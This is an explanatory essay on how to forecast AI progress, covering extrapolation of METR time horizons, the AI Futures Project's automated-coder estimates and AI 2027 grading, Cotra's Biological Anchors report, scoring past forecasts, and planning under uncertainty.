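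Equal weights aren't necessarily neutral, because the result depends on how the scenarios are divided. In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, a defender of extrapolation gave equal chances to progress being slower than the trend, on trend or faster, and concluded that AGI had a 66% chance of arriving within five to ten years. Another commenter objected that this ignored a third AI winter or a financial collapse, which could add decades. If "slower" were split into slightly slower, much slower and stopped, on-trend and faster progress would be two of five scenarios, and equal weights would give 40%.

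The AI Futures Project combines several methods to forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. One method extrapolates time horizons and another extrapolates revenue. The forecasters give the most weight to a third, which extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo's median guesses are that AI makes programmers twice as fast today, that the gain (the speedup minus 1) doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speedup. The gain then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. If programmers are only 1.04 times as fast today, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, the same calculation gives about 44 months.

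All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. This is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate teams, because the same people chose the inputs for every method, and they concede that they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. To allow for mistakes in the model, their colleague Brendan Halstead lowered its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. The group's forecasts also assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so a forecast of what will actually happen has to include the possibility of pauses.

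### Why the weights change with distance

In February 2027, the faster path would be less than six times as high as the slower one. By February 2031, it would be about 5,800 times as high, so a five-year forecast depends almost entirely on the weights given to the two paths.

The trend's age gives a first estimate of how much weight to put on its continuing. By Lindy's law, the pace since April 2024 had, as of December 2026, a 73% chance of lasting another year but only a 35% chance of lasting another five. The remaining weight goes to other paths, and dividing it among them requires knowing what drives the trend. Limits on power and chips matter a great deal to a forecast for 2031 but hardly at all to one for 2027.

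Holden Karnofsky, in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, compares such forecasts to watching water heat up. Water at 150°F isn't bubbling, so no one could predict from a record of past bubbles that it ever will. Someone who tracks the temperature can still predict that it will boil at 212°F. He doubts that anyone can extrapolate how impressive AI is, partly because researchers disagree about which results are impressive, and because AI beat the best chess players long before it could reliably tell dogs from cats.

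METR's chart has since given forecasters a steadier measure to extrapolate than how impressive AI systems seem. But it has not solved Karnofsky's problem for long forecasts, because nobody knows what time horizon AI would need to reach to automate research. The AI Futures Project gives this as one of its reasons for adding other methods.

Detailed forecasts also tend to get less accurate the further ahead they look. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a scenario describing each year from 2022 to 2026. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded its predictions for the first three years. The share judged totally correct fell each year, from seven of nine for 2022 to five of ten for 2023 and seven of sixteen for 2024. That is still an impressive record for a scenario written before ChatGPT.

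### How past forecasts turned out

In March 2025 METR estimated that time horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019. The best model released that February, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. Extending the trend over the 346 days until Claude Opus 4.6 came out gives a forecast of about 3.2 hours. METR measured about 12 hours, almost four times the forecast.

METR changed its tasks in between, which could explain part of the gap. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. If it raised the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 55% too, the old suite would have given nearly eight hours, still more than twice the forecast. The main mistake was the choice of years. METR's data for 2024 and early 2025 suggested a doubling time of about three and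 a half months, which would have given a forecast of 9.5 hours, though that rate was based on few models at the time.

People forecasting individual benchmarks did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives results for 421 people, most of whom claimed some experience in AI. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

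| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 | Close |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 41% | Close |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 81% | Too fast |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 73% | Too slow |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
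| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% | Too fast |

An out-of-date starting figure explains only part of the error in the revenue forecast. The three companies' actual revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion a year. Many respondents assumed revenue would at most triple, which would have brought it to $19.2 billion, but it grew 4.8-fold.

Forecasters with less interest in AI were further off. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier contests. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025.

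A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. On this question the superforecasters scored 0.95 and the experts 0.84. Yudkowsky's 16% would have scored 0.71, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. One question isn't enough to rank forecasters reliably, because an event correctly given a 2.3% chance will sometimes happen.

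Nobody can yet score forecasts of AGI itself, but a forecaster who keeps revising in the same direction was probably adjusting too slowly. Sarma and colleagues report that estimates using the definitions of AGI on Metaculus, a website that pools people's forecasts, fell from about 50 years away to about five by 2025. Metaculus's median date for the first general AI system then moved later by about two years, to October 2032 as of July 2026. In the latest large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey taken the year before.

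Kokotajlo has revised his forecasts in both directions. The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later during 2025. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved his median date for an automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, mostly predicted faster progress for 2025 than occurred. It describes how AI could automate programming and become superintelligent during 2027. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, rose from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, about a fifth of the predicted rise to 85%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October instead of June, but its annualised revenue of about $20 billion slightly exceeded the predicted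 $18 billion.

The 65% depends on how the group combined its results. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the group averaged within categories first. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75%. When the group graded the forecast again in mid-2026, it put the pace at 70–90%, but by then it had dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores.

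The latest evidence is mixed. In the AI 2027 scenario, AI makes AI software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. Infobae reports that METR attributed about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI and put the plausible range for the overall speedup at 1.3 to 3 times. If the pace has doubled, AI's part is a speedup of about 1.8 times, close to the scenario's figure, although the two measure slightly different things. Thezvi puts reality several months ahead of the scenario, and notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Naam, however, concludes from OpenAI's data on real research tasks that AI is well behind the scenario.

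AI 2027 was never its authors' central forecast, so a score for the scenario doesn't measure how accurate their forecasts were. The group's model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Eli Lifland, one of the authors, had a later median of 2030 because he expected that the model had left something out.

### The Biological Anchors forecast

Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* report (2020) forecast AGI by estimating how much computation it would take to train and when developers could afford that much. She based the computation estimate partly on comparisons with the human brain. Her estimates of when AGI would arrive centred on the 2050s.

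Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's inputs with later figures from Epoch AI. She was close on spending and on the price of computation, but she expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and they became about three times as efficient. Mainly because of this, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. In her forecast, effective compute had to grow by about twelve powers of ten, which takes 22 years at 3.6-fold a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. Her full model was more complicated, but when a reviewer put Epoch AI's figures into a later version of it, it gave 2030 as the date for AGI.

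Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match an older program had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. She lowered that figure because she thought a narrow, well-defined task might exaggerate progress, but even 1.7 would have been much too low. She wrote at the time that she had spent less effort on this input than on any other main part of the model.

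One commenter suspected that social pressure had determined the answer in advance, and that Cotra would have adjusted another input if this one had pointed to an earlier date. Alexander replied that she had little choice, because the study she used was the only suitable one available. The commenter pointed out that Cotra's later revision shortened the forecast through several other changes, so she must have had some choice. This shows that the model could have given a range of dates, but it doesn't establish a motive.

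*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that estimating the computation AGI needs was the hard part, and that Cotra got it badly wrong. Nobody can confirm that until someone builds AGI, and until then the corrected date of 2030 can be checked only against current opinion, with which it agrees. The record so far supports the narrower criticism that Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecasts, partly because it used single values for inputs that should have been ranges. A mixture over several rates of algorithmic progress would have given the early dates more weight.

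Forecasts from the long METR trend, the superforecasters and Cotra had AI's abilities, or the inputs behind them, growing too slowly. AI 2027 predicted faster progress overall than occurred, and forecasters also expected the public to react sooner than it did. The exception was revenue, which even people who expected rapid progress in AI underestimated.

### How much a good record proves

These results are less independent than they look. Epoch AI notes that scores on the survey's five benchmarks tend to rise together, perhaps because they reflect the same underlying ability. Suppose one forecaster gives a fast year a 50% chance and another gives it 25%. If all five benchmarks rise quickly, counting them as independent results favours the first forecaster by 32 to 1, but the ratio is only 2 to 1 if they all reflect the same fast year.

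A few years of continued growth do little to show which forecast is better. Someone who thinks the trend has a 5% chance of breaking each year would give it an 86% chance of surviving three years, while someone who puts the yearly risk at 20% would give it 51%. Three years of survival therefore favour the first forecast by only 1.7 to 1, even though the two differ greatly about the next decade. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on the year's questions as those who expected them later.

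The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, makes the more basic complaint that AI 2027's timeline model had been tested very little against past data. In one version, which received about 40% of the weight, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so the curve reaches infinity before the end of 2029 whether it starts from 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. Running the model backwards, titotal found it implied that AI research was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. One of the model's authors had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%.

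Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted some of the corrections and awarded titotal $500, but they still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. They asked which better-tested model people should use instead. titotal declined to offer one and recommended plans that can work under very different outcomes.

For the next year or two, a plain exponential with wide error bars is a reasonable answer to their question, because forecasters can test it on earlier years. The group later found that time horizons in 2025 had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the model. But that match is almost no evidence about whether growth will shoot upwards later, as in the more elaborate curve. After a year, a curve whose doublings each take 10% less time than the last is only about 20% higher than an exponential that started at the same rate, and METR's measurements are too noisy to detect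 that difference.

### Belief and planning

A forecaster's probability should depend only on the evidence, but whether to act on it also depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose a government can prepare for AI with a month-long horizon for $1 billion, and being caught unprepared would cost it $20 billion. If preparing prevents the whole loss, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of such AI is above 1/20, or 5%. Every weighting in the earlier table gives a chance of at least 13%, so the sceptic and the enthusiast should both want the government to prepare.

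Suppose a company can build a data centre for $10 billion that will return $15 billion if AI reaches that level on time and nothing otherwise. The data centre is profitable on average only if the chance of AI reaching that level on time is more than two thirds. None of the weights gives a chance above 34%, so neither the sceptic nor the enthusiast should build it.

Some precautions aren't worthwhile even when the stakes are high. If the government's preparations would prevent only a tenth of the loss, they are worthwhile only when the chance of continued growth is above 50%. High stakes also don't make continued growth more likely, so someone who reports a 50% chance because the consequences would be serious, when the evidence supports 25%, will score worse on average and mislead anyone who faces different costs.

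Sarma and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on triggers for reconsidering plans, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. This avoids taking every precaution now, but exponential growth leaves little time to respond. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows from a week of work to a month in about eight months. A government that needs two years to prepare for month-long tasks would have to start six doublings earlier, at a horizon of about 2.6 hours. The best models passed that level in the second half of 2025.

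### What to write down beforehand

A forecast can be scored fairly only if the forecaster has fixed its terms in advance. For the time horizon, these include the success rate, the date and the version of METR's task suite. The old suite can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so scoring a forecast of 91 hours requires the newer, longer tasks and a rule for comparing their results with those from the old suite. Running several older models on both suites would provide that rule.

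The forecaster should also decide whether unreleased models count, since including them raised the estimate of Anthropic's speedup, and how to score the forecast if companies pause training. A pause could void a forecast of what is technically possible, but a forecast of what will happen should count it as part of the outcome.

Forecasters should record their weights, their probabilities for particular thresholds, and the scoring rule. It also helps to state what evidence would change a verdict. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) does this for an essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, and four as undecided, and it lists the evidence that would reverse each judgement.

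In the worked forecast, a reading below 34 hours in February 2027 would be a sensible first sign of a break. Such a reading has a 50% chance on the slower path but only a 7% chance on the on-trend path, so it would raise the weight on the slower path from 25% to 78%. A reading above 192 hours would raise the weight on the faster path from 25% to 61%. Because one measurement can easily be wrong by a factor of two, the forecaster could require a second reading beyond the same threshold, from another company's next leading model, before declaring a break.
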